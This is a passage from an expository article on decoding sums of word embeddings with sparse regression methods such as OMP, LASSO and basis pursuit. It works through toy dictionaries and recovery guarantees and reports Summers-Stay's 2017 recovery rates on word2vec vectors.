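# Recovering the words in a sum of word embeddings by sparse regression, and how far to trust the result

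## Word vectors, their sums, and the problem of undoing a sum

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of several hundred numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. People often need a vector for a phrase, a film review or a set of concepts, and the simplest way to get one is to add the vectors of the words in it.

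Adding word vectors can often be undone, even though the sum of dozens of words is a list no longer than the vector for one word. Sparse regression, a family of methods that explain a quantity using as few ingredients as possible, can often work out from the sum which words went in. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, remark that people had generally treated the addition as a one-way operation. White, Togneri and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, published what was, to their knowledge, the first method for recovering a sentence's words from their sum.

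### How a word gets its vector

The two best-known learning methods are word2vec, developed at Google, and GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two versions of word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words version averages the vectors of the words around a gap (four before and four after worked best) and uses the average to predict the missing word. The skip-gram version predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

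Skip-gram gives every word w two vectors, an "input" vector v and an "output" vector v′. The model's probability that word o turns up near word w is proportional to

exp(v′ₒ · v_w)

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts all the vectors to make the neighbours that really occur in the text as probable as possible. Computing these probabilities exactly means summing over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore proposed an easier exercise, negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell a real neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words.

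GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together. It then fits vectors so that the inner product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count.

Either way, words that appear in similar contexts require similar predictions, so training gives them similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

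### Why people add the vectors

Sums of word vectors turn out to be meaningful. When Mikolov, Sutskever and their co-authors added the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital", the closest entry in their vocabulary was "Hanoi". For "Russian" plus "river", "Volga River" was among the closest four. They explain this through the exponential in the training objective. For two words a and b,

exp(v′ₒ · (v_a + v_b)) = exp(v′ₒ · v_a) × exp(v′ₒ · v_b)

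so adding two vectors amounts to multiplying two sets of predictions. A context word scores highly with the sum only if both a and b make it likely, and the product behaves like a logical AND. If "Volga River" often shares a sentence with "Russian" and "river", its own vector has to make similar predictions, and so it lies near their sum.

This argument is informal and doesn't cover every phrase. The same paper gives "Air Canada" as an example of a phrase whose meaning can't be derived from the meanings of "air" and "Canada". *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) proves an upper bound on the error from using the average of two word vectors in place of a vector learned directly for the phrase. The bound is tighter when the two words occur more exclusively together. "Air" and "Canada" mostly occur apart, so the bound guarantees little for them. The word2vec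 team found such phrases by counting and gave each one its own entry in the vocabulary.

Addition may not be the best way to combine meanings. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, called addition by far the most common method but found that multiplying vectors entry by entry agreed better with human judgements of sentence similarity. Addition has stayed common because it takes little computation and works well. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, presented an unsupervised scheme built on word embeddings as a strong baseline for sentence representation.

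Many authors average word vectors instead of adding them. This makes little difference to recovering the words, because an average of k vectors is their sum with every weight reduced from 1 to 1/k. Rescaling the result to length 1, which is also common, removes the overall scale, so a decoder can recover only the ratios between the weights.

Adding word vectors permanently destroys word order. The sum of "John", "loves" and "Mary" is the same vector whoever loves whom. Mitchell and Lapata borrow a pair of sentences from earlier work by Landauer and colleagues. In one, an office worker with a drinking problem has hit the bottle. In the other, a drunken office manager has hit a sales worker with a bottle. The two sentences use the same words, apart from a few small ones such as "the", so their sums would be nearly identical.

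Even a perfect decoder therefore returns a bag of words, and anyone who wants the sentence has to guess the order. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023), a paper on reconstructing private text from its embedding, criticizes earlier attacks for recovering only sets of words. An attacker who recovers "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" may conclude that Bob likes Alice when in fact Alice likes Bob. Knowledge of English often suggests the right order, but the vector doesn't record it.

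Unequal weights could preserve word order in the sum. Summers-Stay and his co-authors suggest giving the first word weight 1, the second weight 2 and so on, so that a decoder that recovers the weights also recovers the order. They call the idea undeveloped and note that such sums would no longer place similar sentences near each other, which was a large part of the reason for adding vectors.

### The sum as an equation

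Call the set of candidate words the dictionary, and let N be its size. Write each word's vector as a column of d numbers and set the N columns side by side to form a matrix A. A text then corresponds to a list x of N counts, one for each dictionary word, saying how often that word occurs. This list is the bag of words, and nearly all of it is zeros. The words with non-zero entries are the support of x, and k is the number of vectors in the sum. Adding up the vectors of the text is the same as multiplying A by x:

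z = Ax

*A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018) puts the problem in this form and treats the d numbers of z as d linear measurements of the bag of words. This connects the problem to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies when a long list of mostly zeros can be recovered from a few measurements.

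Mitchell and Lapata's paper has a toy vocabulary small enough to work through by hand. Its vectors are invented counts of how often a word appears near each of five context words, but the arithmetic is the same as for learned embeddings.

| Context word | horse | run | ride | horse + run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| stable | 6 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| village | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| gallop | 10 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
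| jockey | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Here d is 5 and N is 3. Someone given only the last column and the dictionary has five equations in three unknown weights. Ordinary algebra finds the only solution, which is 1 for "horse", 1 for "run" and 0 for "ride".

Now throw away three of the rows and keep only "village" and "gallop". The vectors become (2, 10) for "horse", (4, 4) for "run" and (7, 9) for "ride", and the sum is (6, 14). With two equations and three unknowns, the weights

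horse = 1 + 2t, run = 1 + 13t, ride = −8t

reproduce the sum exactly for any number t whatsoever. The true answer is the case t = 0, and nothing in the equations favours it. At t = −1/13, for instance, "run" drops out completely and the sum becomes 11/13 of a "horse" plus 8/13 of a "ride".

Real dictionaries are a far more extreme case of this second situation. With 300-dimensional vectors and 100,000 words, there are 300 equations for 100,000 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 99,700 dimensions.

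The solution is to assume that few entries of x are non-zero. This is a safe assumption for a sentence, which uses perhaps twenty of the 100,000 words. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the mathematical result behind this approach. If any 2k columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then at most one x with k or fewer non-zero entries can produce a given z. Suppose two different ones, x and x′, both produced z. Then Ax = Ax′, so A(x − x′) = 0. Since x − x′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, it would combine at most 2k columns of A into zero, which their linear independence rules out.

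In the two-row toy, any two columns are independent, so the result covers k = 1: if z is a single dictionary word, no other single word fits it. The result doesn't cover k = 2, and a combination of "horse" and "ride" could also be written as a combination of "horse" and "run". For 300-dimensional vectors in general position (no 300 of them linearly dependent), the limit is k = 150.

A decoder could also use the fact that a text contains each word a whole number of times, never a negative number. In the toy case, that alone singles out t = 0. However, the usual methods of sparse recovery allow fractional weights, and an averaged or weighted sum has fractional weights anyway.

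Even when only one sparse answer exists, it can be hard to find. The obvious method tries every possible support, and there are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten words from 100,000. There is probably no fast method that always works. *Analysis of the equivalence relationship between l0-minimization and lp-minimization* recounts Natarajan's proof that finding the sparsest solution of such a system is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. White and his co-authors proved that their own version of the task, choosing the vectors whose sum comes closest to a target, is also NP-hard. They showed that a method that always solved it could also solve the subset-sum problem, a well-known hard problem that asks whether some of a given set of integers add up to zero.

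These statements are about the worst case. LASSO and orthogonal matching pursuit, the main algorithms of sparse regression, are fast because they replace the exact search with an easier one, but they can return wrong words even when k is far below d/2.

### Reading a sum by its nearest neighbours

A much simpler decoder, which solves no equations, computes the cosine between z and every word vector in the dictionary and lists the words that score highest. *Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph* (Summers-Stay, 2017) used this method as a baseline, adding up randomly chosen word vectors and checking whether all of them were among the 20 nearest neighbours of the sum. The method does very well with two words but breaks down after a few more.

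Some arithmetic explains both facts. If k vectors of length 1 are roughly perpendicular, as those of unrelated words tend to be, their sum has length about √k and its cosine with each of them is about 1/√k. For two words that is 0.71, far above the sum's cosine with an unrelated word. For ten words it is 0.32, which is closer to the cosines of words outside the sum.

The greater danger comes from words related to those in the sum. A word outside the sum with a similarity of s to every word in it has a cosine of s√k with the sum, which exceeds the 1/√k of the words in the sum when s is greater than 1/k. With two words in the sum, an outside word must have a similarity above 0.5 to each of them to outrank both. With ten, a similarity above 0.1 to each is enough. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li found an extreme example when they averaged the vectors of a long list of fruits. The closest word in the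 dictionary to the result was "fruit", which names the category rather than a particular fruit.

The toy vocabulary shows the same failure, even with all five rows. The cosine with the sum is 0.956 for "horse" and 0.929 for "run", but 0.959 for "ride", so picking the top two gives "ride" and "horse". Solving the five equations with the same numbers gave the right answer unambiguously.

Nearest-neighbour reading scores each candidate separately and never checks whether the chosen words add up to z. It can also return a word that wasn't in the sum. The sum of "Russian" and "river" lands near "Volga River", which is useful to someone who wants the combined meaning but misleading to someone who wants to know which words were added.

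A partial solution is to find the word nearest to the sum, subtract its vector, and search again with the remainder. Summers-Stay and his co-authors credit this method to Pentti Kanerva, a pioneer of computing with very long vectors, who noted that it works only for small sets.

### Two different questions about a decomposition

So far z has been an actual sum of word vectors from the dictionary. The person running the experiment chose the words, so they can check definitively whether a method recovers them.

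The algorithm's output is harder to interpret when the vector's origin is unknown, because the algorithm will nearly always return some list of words. In the two-row toy example, the vector (5, −3) is two numbers picked arbitrarily, but it equals exactly −1 "horse" plus 1.75 "run". Likewise, any 300 linearly independent word vectors can reproduce every 300-dimensional vector, including random noise, if the weights can take any value. An exact fit alone is therefore no evidence that somebody made the vector by adding words. A fit with very few words would be better evidence, since most vectors don't have one.

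Even then the meaning may be unclear. According to Summers-Stay and his co-authors, a vector halfway between "apple" and "pear" could represent a nashi, an Asian fruit that resembles both and may be missing from the dictionary. It could equally represent the set containing an apple and a pear, or an object with an even chance of being either one. They concede that nobody can tell which by looking at the vector. A flawless decoder would return the same two words with the same weights in each case, and only knowing how the vector was made could settle which meaning is right.

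## How LASSO and orthogonal matching pursuit take a sum apart

A sum small enough to check by hand shows what both algorithms do. The dictionary contains four invented three-dimensional word vectors, all of length 1, so the inner product of any two is also their cosine.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| astronomer | (1, 0, 0) |
| physicist | (0, 1, 0) |
| camera | (0, 0, 1) |
| telescope | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

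"Camera" has no similarity to either scientist. "Telescope" has a similarity of 0.6 to "astronomer" and 0.8 to "camera". The vector to decode is

z = astronomer + physicist = (1, 1, 0)

so d is 3, N is 4 and k is 2. Three equations can't pin down four weights. Every exact answer has the form

astronomer = 1 − 0.6t, physicist = 1, camera = −0.8t, telescope = t

for some number t, and the true one is t = 0.

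### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds a list of words one at a time. It keeps track of the residual, the part of z that the listed words don't account for, which at the start is z itself. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of the residual with every word in the dictionary, and add the word with the largest absolute value to the list.
2. Refit the weights of all the listed words together, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to z.
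3. Subtract that weighted sum from z to get the new residual.

The rounds end when the list has reached a chosen length or the residual is close enough to zero.

In the toy example, the first round gives inner products of 1 for "astronomer", 1 for "physicist", 0 for "camera" and 0.6 for "telescope". It doesn't matter which of the two tied words OMP picks first. If it picks "astronomer", the best weight is 1, which leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0). In the second round, "physicist" scores 1 and every other word scores 0. Refitting gives both words a weight of 1 and leaves a residual of zero, so OMP stops with the right answer.

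Without the refit, this would be plain matching pursuit, a close relative of the subtract-and-search-again method Kanerva described. The refit leaves the residual perpendicular to every word on the list, so those words score 0 in the next round. Tropp (2004) points out in *Greed is Good* that OMP therefore never picks the same word twice. A word that occurs twice in a text instead gets one entry with a weight of 2. For the same reason, the residual reaches zero after at most d rounds, whatever z was.

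OMP is cheap. A round with 100,000 words of 300 dimensions takes about 30 million multiplications for the scores, plus a small refit.

### LASSO

LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", chooses all the weights at once. It looks for the x that minimizes

½‖z − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

LASSO minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is half the squared length of the residual. The second is the total absolute size of the weights, ‖x‖₁, multiplied by a penalty λ that the user sets. Each unit of absolute weight adds λ to the sum, so LASSO includes a word only if doing so reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

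Penalizing the sum of the *squared* weights instead of their absolute values wouldn't produce short lists of words. In the toy example, the exact answer with the smallest sum of squares is t = 0.3, which is 0.82 "astronomer", 1 "physicist", −0.24 "camera" and 0.3 "telescope". It uses all four words because moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to a squared penalty. With absolute values, that small change adds as much to the penalty as the same increase in the size of a larger weight. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) shows the same contrast on a signal made of a single waveform, which the squared penalty spread over many.

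Standard optimization theory gives a simple test for a LASSO solution. Each word's inner product with the residual must be λ if its weight is positive, −λ if its weight is negative, and between −λ and λ if its weight is zero.

With λ = 0.2, the solution to the toy problem is 0.8 "astronomer" plus 0.8 "physicist", which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.2, 0). The residual's inner product with both words is 0.2, as required, compared with 0.12 for "telescope" and 0 for "camera".

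So LASSO finds the right words but gives them weights that are too small, which is the "shrinkage" in its name. Raising the weight of "astronomer" from 0.8 to 1 would remove 0.02 from the error term but add 0.04 to the penalty, so the optimum stays at 0.8. Chen and his co-authors explain that when the dictionary vectors are all perpendicular, LASSO moves every word's inner product with z towards zero by λ and drops the words that reach zero.

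Once LASSO has selected the words, an ordinary least-squares fit on those words alone can correct the weights. This fit has no penalty, so it returns 1 and 1. Summers-Stay and colleagues finish their decoding with an exact solution of this kind, which works whenever the selected list is short enough and includes all the right words.

Changing λ traces out a path of solutions. In the toy problem, every weight is zero when λ is 1 or more. Below 1, each scientist gets a weight of 1 − λ, and the inner product of "telescope" with the residual is 0.6λ, which is always less than λ. Any λ between 0 and 1 therefore selects the right words. In a real dictionary, words enter and leave the solution as λ falls, and Summers-Stay and his co-authors say that the right value can be hard to choose.

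Noise gives one way of choosing λ. If every entry of z carries random noise of typical size σ, the noise will match some dictionary words by accident, and λ should be large enough to exclude these matches. For vectors of length 1, Chen and his co-authors set

λ = σ√(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about the size of the largest accidental match among N words, and for 100,000 words it comes to 4.8σ.

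The effect of a given λ depends on how the error term and the sum are scaled. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) divides the error term by d as well as by 2, so the same solution has a λ that is d times smaller. If a sum of ten words is divided by 10 to give an average, λ must also be divided by 10 to select the same words.

### Basis pursuit

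As λ shrinks to zero, LASSO tolerates less and less error, and in the limit it becomes basis pursuit:

minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to Ax = z

Basis pursuit considers only weights that reproduce the sum exactly and picks the set with the smallest total absolute weight. It has no λ to choose and no shrinkage to correct. In the toy example, the total is 2 + 1.2t for small positive t and 2 + 2.4|t| for negative t, and it keeps growing as t moves further from 0. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, the right answer.

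Chen and his co-authors solved basis pursuit as a linear program, a type of optimization problem for which fast, reliable software exists. They wrote each weight as a positive part minus a negative part, which turns the total absolute weight into a plain sum. Linear programming theory also guarantees a solution with at most d non-zero weights, so with 300-dimensional vectors, basis pursuit never needs more than 300 words, even when they are the wrong words.

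### The astrophysicist

Now replace "telescope" with a word that resembles both scientists. Summers-Stay and his co-authors note that the average of "astronomer" and "physicist" typically lies close to "astrophysicist", so let

astrophysicist = (0.7, 0.7, 0.14)

whose length is 1 to three decimal places. The sum is still z = (1, 1, 0), and its cosine with "astrophysicist" is 0.99.

Here is what OMP does, with each word's inner product with the residual in the middle columns:

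| Round | astronomer | physicist | camera | astrophysicist | Weights after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.40 astrophysicist |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0 | 1.43 astrophysicist, −0.2 camera |

"Astrophysicist" wins the first round easily. It accounts for so much of z that little remains of either scientist, and the largest thing left over is the small third coordinate that "astrophysicist" introduced. "Camera", with a negative weight, removes it. The final answer is

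1.43 astrophysicist − 0.2 camera = (1, 1, 0)

(the first weight is exactly 1/0.7). The residual is zero and the list has two words, as in the true answer, but neither word was in the sum.

Basis pursuit returns the same wrong answer. The absolute values of its weights add up to 1.63, while the true weights add up to 2. Each unit of "astrophysicist" replaces 0.7 of "astronomer" and 0.7 of "physicist", which lowers the total by 1.4. It also adds 1 for itself and 0.14 for the "camera" needed to cancel the third coordinate, so the net reduction is 0.26. The total is therefore smallest when "astrophysicist" replaces both words completely.

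LASSO does no better at any λ. "Astrophysicist" enters the solution at λ = 1.4 and is the only word in it until λ falls to about 0.17, when "camera" joins with a negative weight. The scientists never appear. Refitting can't help, because it only adjusts the weights of words that LASSO has selected.

Even an exhaustive search for the shortest exact answer couldn't settle the matter, since both answers have two words. (Any four vectors in three dimensions are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness result for sparse answers doesn't cover pairs here.)

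Chen and his co-authors found a similar problem in signal processing. They added two cosine waves with very close frequencies and decomposed the sum using a dictionary of finely spaced frequencies. Matching pursuit first picked a frequency between the two, then used its later steps to correct for that choice. Basis pursuit identified both frequencies correctly. Basis pursuit therefore avoids some blends that a greedy method selects, though not "astrophysicist".

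### A wrong word stays on OMP's list

OMP never removes a word it has chosen. Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019), in *A Survey on Compressive Sensing*, call this problematic, because after one wrong pick the algorithm can't end with exactly the right list. They describe a variant, compressive sampling matching pursuit, that adds several candidates at a time, refits, and keeps only the words with the largest weights.

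If OMP keeps going after it picks a wrong word, a later refit may reduce that word's weight to zero, but this may take a very long time. Shaobing Chen, who co-wrote the basis pursuit paper, constructed a signal that is an equal mixture of 10 vectors from a dictionary of 1,024. Each of the other 1,014 vectors is a blend of the signal and a direction of its own. OMP picks all 1,014 of them before it picks any of the right ten. The 1,024 vectors are linearly independent, so the exact answer is unique and can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

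Trained word vectors aren't as extreme as this, but Khodak (2018) reports in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* that greedy methods such as OMP sometimes work poorly on them, while methods based on the total absolute weight work well.

### Forbidding negative weights

The wrong answer has a feature that no bag of words can have, which is a negative count. Non-negative basis pursuit uses this fact:

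minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to Ax = z and every weight ≥ 0

With "astrophysicist" in the dictionary, every exact answer has the form

astronomer = physicist = 1 − 0.7t, camera = −0.14t, astrophysicist = t

The coefficient on "camera" is non-negative only if t is zero or less, and the coefficient on "astrophysicist" only if t is zero or more. So t must be 0, and the non-negative method returns "astronomer" plus "physicist".

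The non-negative version of OMP also finds the right words. It ignores negative inner products and keeps all weights at zero or above when it refits. It still picks "astrophysicist" first, with a weight of 1.40. It can't use "camera" in the second round, so it picks "astronomer" or "physicist". If it picks "astronomer", the refit gives 1.37 "astrophysicist" and 0.04 "astronomer". The third round adds "physicist", and the best fit is then 1 for "astronomer", 1 for "physicist" and 0 for "astrophysicist". Someone who stopped after two rounds because they knew the sum had two words would get the wrong answer.

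Non-negative LASSO needs a small λ to recover the words in the sum. At λ = 0.2 it returns only "astrophysicist", with a weight of 1.2. The scientists enter the solution only when λ is below about 0.065, and the weight on "astrophysicist" then shrinks to zero as λ does. A refit on the three selected words would remove "astrophysicist" in one step.

Banning negative weights doesn't always work. Suppose the last number in "astrophysicist" had the opposite sign, making the vector (0.7, 0.7, −0.14). Then 1.43 "astrophysicist" *plus* 0.2 "camera" gives z exactly. Both weights are positive, their total is 1.63, and non-negative basis pursuit returns this answer. Requiring whole-number weights would exclude it, but Mousavi and his co-authors note that restricting the weights to such a discrete set makes even the search for the smallest total NP-hard.

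Khodak shows that non-negative basis pursuit recovers a set of words, whatever their positive weights, exactly when their vectors are the corners of a single face of the smallest convex solid that contains all the word vectors and the origin.

A face is a part of the solid that a plane can touch without cutting into the rest. In algebra, this means some vector h has an inner product of 1 with every word in the sum and less than 1 with every other word. For the original "astrophysicist", h = (1, 1, −3) works, with inner products of 1 for both scientists, −3 for "camera" and 0.98 for "astrophysicist".

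Such an h guarantees that the true answer has the smallest total weight of any non-negative exact answer. The inner product of h with z equals the true answer's total weight, because each true word contributes its weight times 1. Any other non-negative exact answer gives the same inner product, but as a sum of its weights multiplied by numbers that are at most 1, and less than 1 for at least one word. Its total weight must therefore be larger.

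When the true weights are positive, ordinary basis pursuit requires the inner products of h with the outside words to lie between −1 and 1, because those words could also enter with negative weights. This rules out h = (1, 1, −3), whose inner product with "camera" is −3. No other h works either, so ordinary basis pursuit fails.

### The condition that separates "telescope" from "astrophysicist"

We can use Tropp's exact recovery condition to distinguish the two dictionaries without running either algorithm. Each word outside the sum has a closest approximation as a weighted combination of the words in the sum. If the absolute values of those weights add up to less than 1 for every outside word, both OMP and basis pursuit recover the sum exactly, whatever weights the words have in the sum.

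The best approximation to "telescope" using "astronomer" and "physicist" is 0.6 "astronomer", so "telescope" scores 0.6. "Camera" scores 0, and the first dictionary passes. The best approximation to "astrophysicist" is 0.7 "astronomer" + 0.7 "physicist", so "astrophysicist" scores 1.4 and the second dictionary fails.

The proof for OMP starts from the fact that, as long as OMP has picked only true words, the residual is a combination of true words. The residual's inner product with an outside word is then the same as its inner product with that word's approximation by true words. The outside word's score therefore can't exceed the approximation's total absolute weight times the largest score of any true word. If that total is below 1 for every outside word, OMP picks a true word every round, and because it never picks the same word twice, it has all k words after k rounds.

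For basis pursuit, each outside word in any other exact answer can be replaced by its approximation. The result still adds up to z, because z is a combination of true words, so it must be the true answer. Each replacement reduces the total absolute weight, so the true answer has a smaller total than any other exact answer.

Tropp proves that when the condition fails (and the sparse answers are unique), OMP will fail on some combination of the same words, but it may still recover others. For example, it recovers 2 "astronomer" plus 0.1 "physicist" in the dictionary with "astrophysicist". The first-round scores are 2 for "astronomer" and 1.47 for "astrophysicist", so OMP correctly picks "astronomer", then picks "physicist" in the second round. Basis pursuit gets this sum wrong, returning 1.9 "astronomer", 0.14 "astrophysicist" and −0.02 "camera". Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on which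 words are in the sum and on the signs of their weights, but not on how large the weights are.

OMP can also fail where basis pursuit succeeds. If "astrophysicist" has the vector (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), it is less similar to the two scientists and scores 1.2 on Tropp's condition. OMP still picks it first and ends with 1.67 "astrophysicist" minus 0.88 "camera". Basis pursuit returns the true words, because cancelling the larger third coordinate adds more to the total absolute weight than replacing the two scientists with "astrophysicist" removes. LASSO finds both true words but also includes "astrophysicist". At λ = 0.2 it gives about 0.71 to each scientist and 0.14 to the extra word, which disappears only as λ goes to zero or after a refit.

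OMP is most likely to pick a wrong word when the weights in the sum are roughly equal, because a word that resembles several components then gets a similar contribution from each to its correlation with the sum. Adding different words once each produces such a sum.

### What a whole dictionary can guarantee

Tropp's condition requires knowing which words are in the sum, which is what the decoder is trying to find out. A guarantee that covers all sums of k words must depend on the dictionary alone. The simplest one uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different words in the dictionary. An outside word has a similarity of at most μ to each of the k words in the sum, and those words have at most that much similarity to each other. With these limits, an outside word's score on Tropp's condition is at most

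kμ / (1 − (k − 1)μ)

which is below 1 whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the first toy dictionary, the most similar words are "telescope" and "camera", so μ is 0.8 and k must be below 1.125. The bound therefore guarantees recovery only for single words, although both algorithms decoded the two-word sum correctly. For k = 2, the formula's upper limit on the score is 8, but the actual score was 0.6.

The bound is so pessimistic because one pair of similar words anywhere in the dictionary determines it, even if neither word is in the sum, as with "telescope" and "camera" here. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" and offers a finer measure that adds up the similarities between one word and several others. This measure helps when high similarities are rare for every word, but if one pair has a similarity of 0.8, it too guarantees recovery only for single words.

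No choice of vectors could make the coherence bound useful for long sums. Tropp quotes a lower limit on the coherence of any N vectors in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For 100,000 words in 300 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.058, so even with ideally arranged word vectors, the coherence condition could guarantee recovery of at most nine words. Khodak notes that real word vectors are far from this ideal.

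The restricted isometry property gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires the length of Ax to be close to the length of x for every x with few non-zero entries. Khodak points out that trained word vectors lack this property because the difference between two synonyms' vectors is much too short.

Results for random dictionaries are more encouraging. Wainwright studied LASSO with dictionaries whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and found a sharp threshold. For large problems, LASSO almost always finds exactly the right words if d is above roughly

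2k ln(N − k)

and almost never does if d is below it. (The precise version adds k + 1.) *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008), a later paper, shows that the same threshold holds even when most of the dictionary's entries are zero.

The formula comes from the vector h in the non-negative case. For LASSO to select exactly the right words at some positive λ, the h that is a combination of the words in the sum has to work. If those k words are nearly perpendicular, this h is close to their sum and has length about √k. Its inner product with a random word outside the sum is typically around √(k/d), and the largest of the N − k such inner products is about √(2 ln(N − k)) times that. Requiring the largest to be below 1 gives d > 2k ln(N − k).

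With 300 dimensions, the rule allows about 13 words from a dictionary of 100,000, 16 from one of 10,000, and 10 from one of a million. Dictionary size has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm, but doubling the dimension to 600 raises the 13 to 26. Basis pursuit can do better when z has no noise, because any suitable h will do, not just the particular one that LASSO needs.

Random dictionaries also lack words like "astrophysicist". If h is the sum of two random words in 300 dimensions, its inner product with a word outside the sum has a typical size of 0.08, so an outside word would need about twelve times the typical value to reach 1.

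## The 2017 test: two to ten words, dictionaries up to a million

Trained word vectors include words like "astrophysicist", so the limits for random dictionaries may not hold for them. Summers-Stay measured the limits for trained vectors in 2017, in the paper on deductive reasoning that used nearest-neighbour reading as its baseline. He was building a program that reasons by adding vectors, and he needed to know how many vectors LASSO could separate.

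### Reasoning as a sum

A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Michael Jackson, is a, songwriter). Summers-Stay turned each triple into one vector by subtracting the first entity's vector from the second's, leaving out the predicate ("is a"). He read songwriter − Michael Jackson as "Michael Jackson implies songwriter".

Suppose the knowledge base also contains (songwriter, composes, music). The two facts add up to

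(songwriter − Michael Jackson) + (music − songwriter) = music − Michael Jackson

"Songwriter" occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every middle term of a longer chain. To find a chain of reasoning from one entity to another, the program therefore subtracts the first entity's vector from the second's and looks for a few facts whose vectors add up to the difference. This is the equation z = Ax again, except that the columns of A now represent facts instead of words, and x has a 1 for each fact in the chain and a 0 for every other.

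In the paper's own example the second fact is slightly different: (musician, composes, music). The two facts then add up to

music − Michael Jackson + (songwriter − musician)

and the bracket is an error. It is a fairly small one, because "songwriter" and "musician" have similar vectors. With a similarity of 0.8, for instance, the error has length 0.63, against 1.41 for the difference between two unrelated words. LASSO tolerates some error, so it can return both facts anyway. Summers-Stay wanted this behaviour, since people also skip steps when they first think of an argument. But it means that a list of facts from the solver may not be a valid deduction. Leaving out the predicates adds to the problem, because every relation becomes an implication ("snow implies white"), and he advises restricting which predicates the solver may use.

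### Random words

His first experiment used plain words. The vectors came from Google's 300-dimensional word2vec set, which covers 3 million words and phrases and was trained on about 100 billion words of news. For dictionaries of 1,000 to 1,000,000 entries, he added up randomly chosen vectors and gave the sum to two decoders. Nearest-neighbour reading returned the 20 entries most similar to the sum. LASSO ran with λ = 0.2 and a limit of 20 words. A trial succeeded only if the decoder's list included every word in the sum.

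The table gives the percentage of successes for each decoder.

| Decoder | Dictionary | 2 words | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 47 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10,000 | 100 | 98 | 76 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100,000 | 100 | 91 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,000,000 | 100 | 84 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
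| LASSO | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 88 | 76 | 50 |
| LASSO | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 83 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 83 | 67 | 39 | 11 |
| LASSO | 1,000,000 | 100 | 97 | 88 | 52 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two decoders is widest somewhere between four and eight words, depending on the dictionary. With a 100,000-word dictionary and five words in the sum, nearest-neighbour reading found all five words 6% of the time, and LASSO found them every time. LASSO's success rate fell to 83% at seven words and 11% at ten. With a million-word dictionary it fell earlier and much more steeply, from 88% at four words to 14% at six and 1% at seven.

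The columns show the effect of the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grew, the success rate of nearest-neighbour reading for five words fell from 85% to 25%, 6% and 2%. LASSO's stayed at 98% or more up to 100,000 words, then dropped to 52% at a million. LASSO's success rate fell to one half between eight and nine words with a dictionary of 100,000, and at about five words with a dictionary of a million. Wainwright's rule for random dictionaries of 300 dimensions gives 13 and 10 words for these two sizes. LASSO therefore did worse on word2vec than the rule predicts for random vectors, and the number of words it could recover fell by a larger share when the dictionary grew tenfold.

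These percentages understate how well the decoders found individual words, because a trial fails if even one word is missing. If each of five words had an independent 57% chance of making the list, all five would make it 6% of the time. Likewise, an 80% chance per word would produce LASSO's 11% at ten words. The misses probably weren't independent, so these are rough estimates, but a decoder that scores 6% may still be returning more than half of the words.

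### What random vectors would do

Estimating the interference between random vectors helps show how much of this failure is due to adding too many vectors in too few dimensions and how much is due to word2vec.

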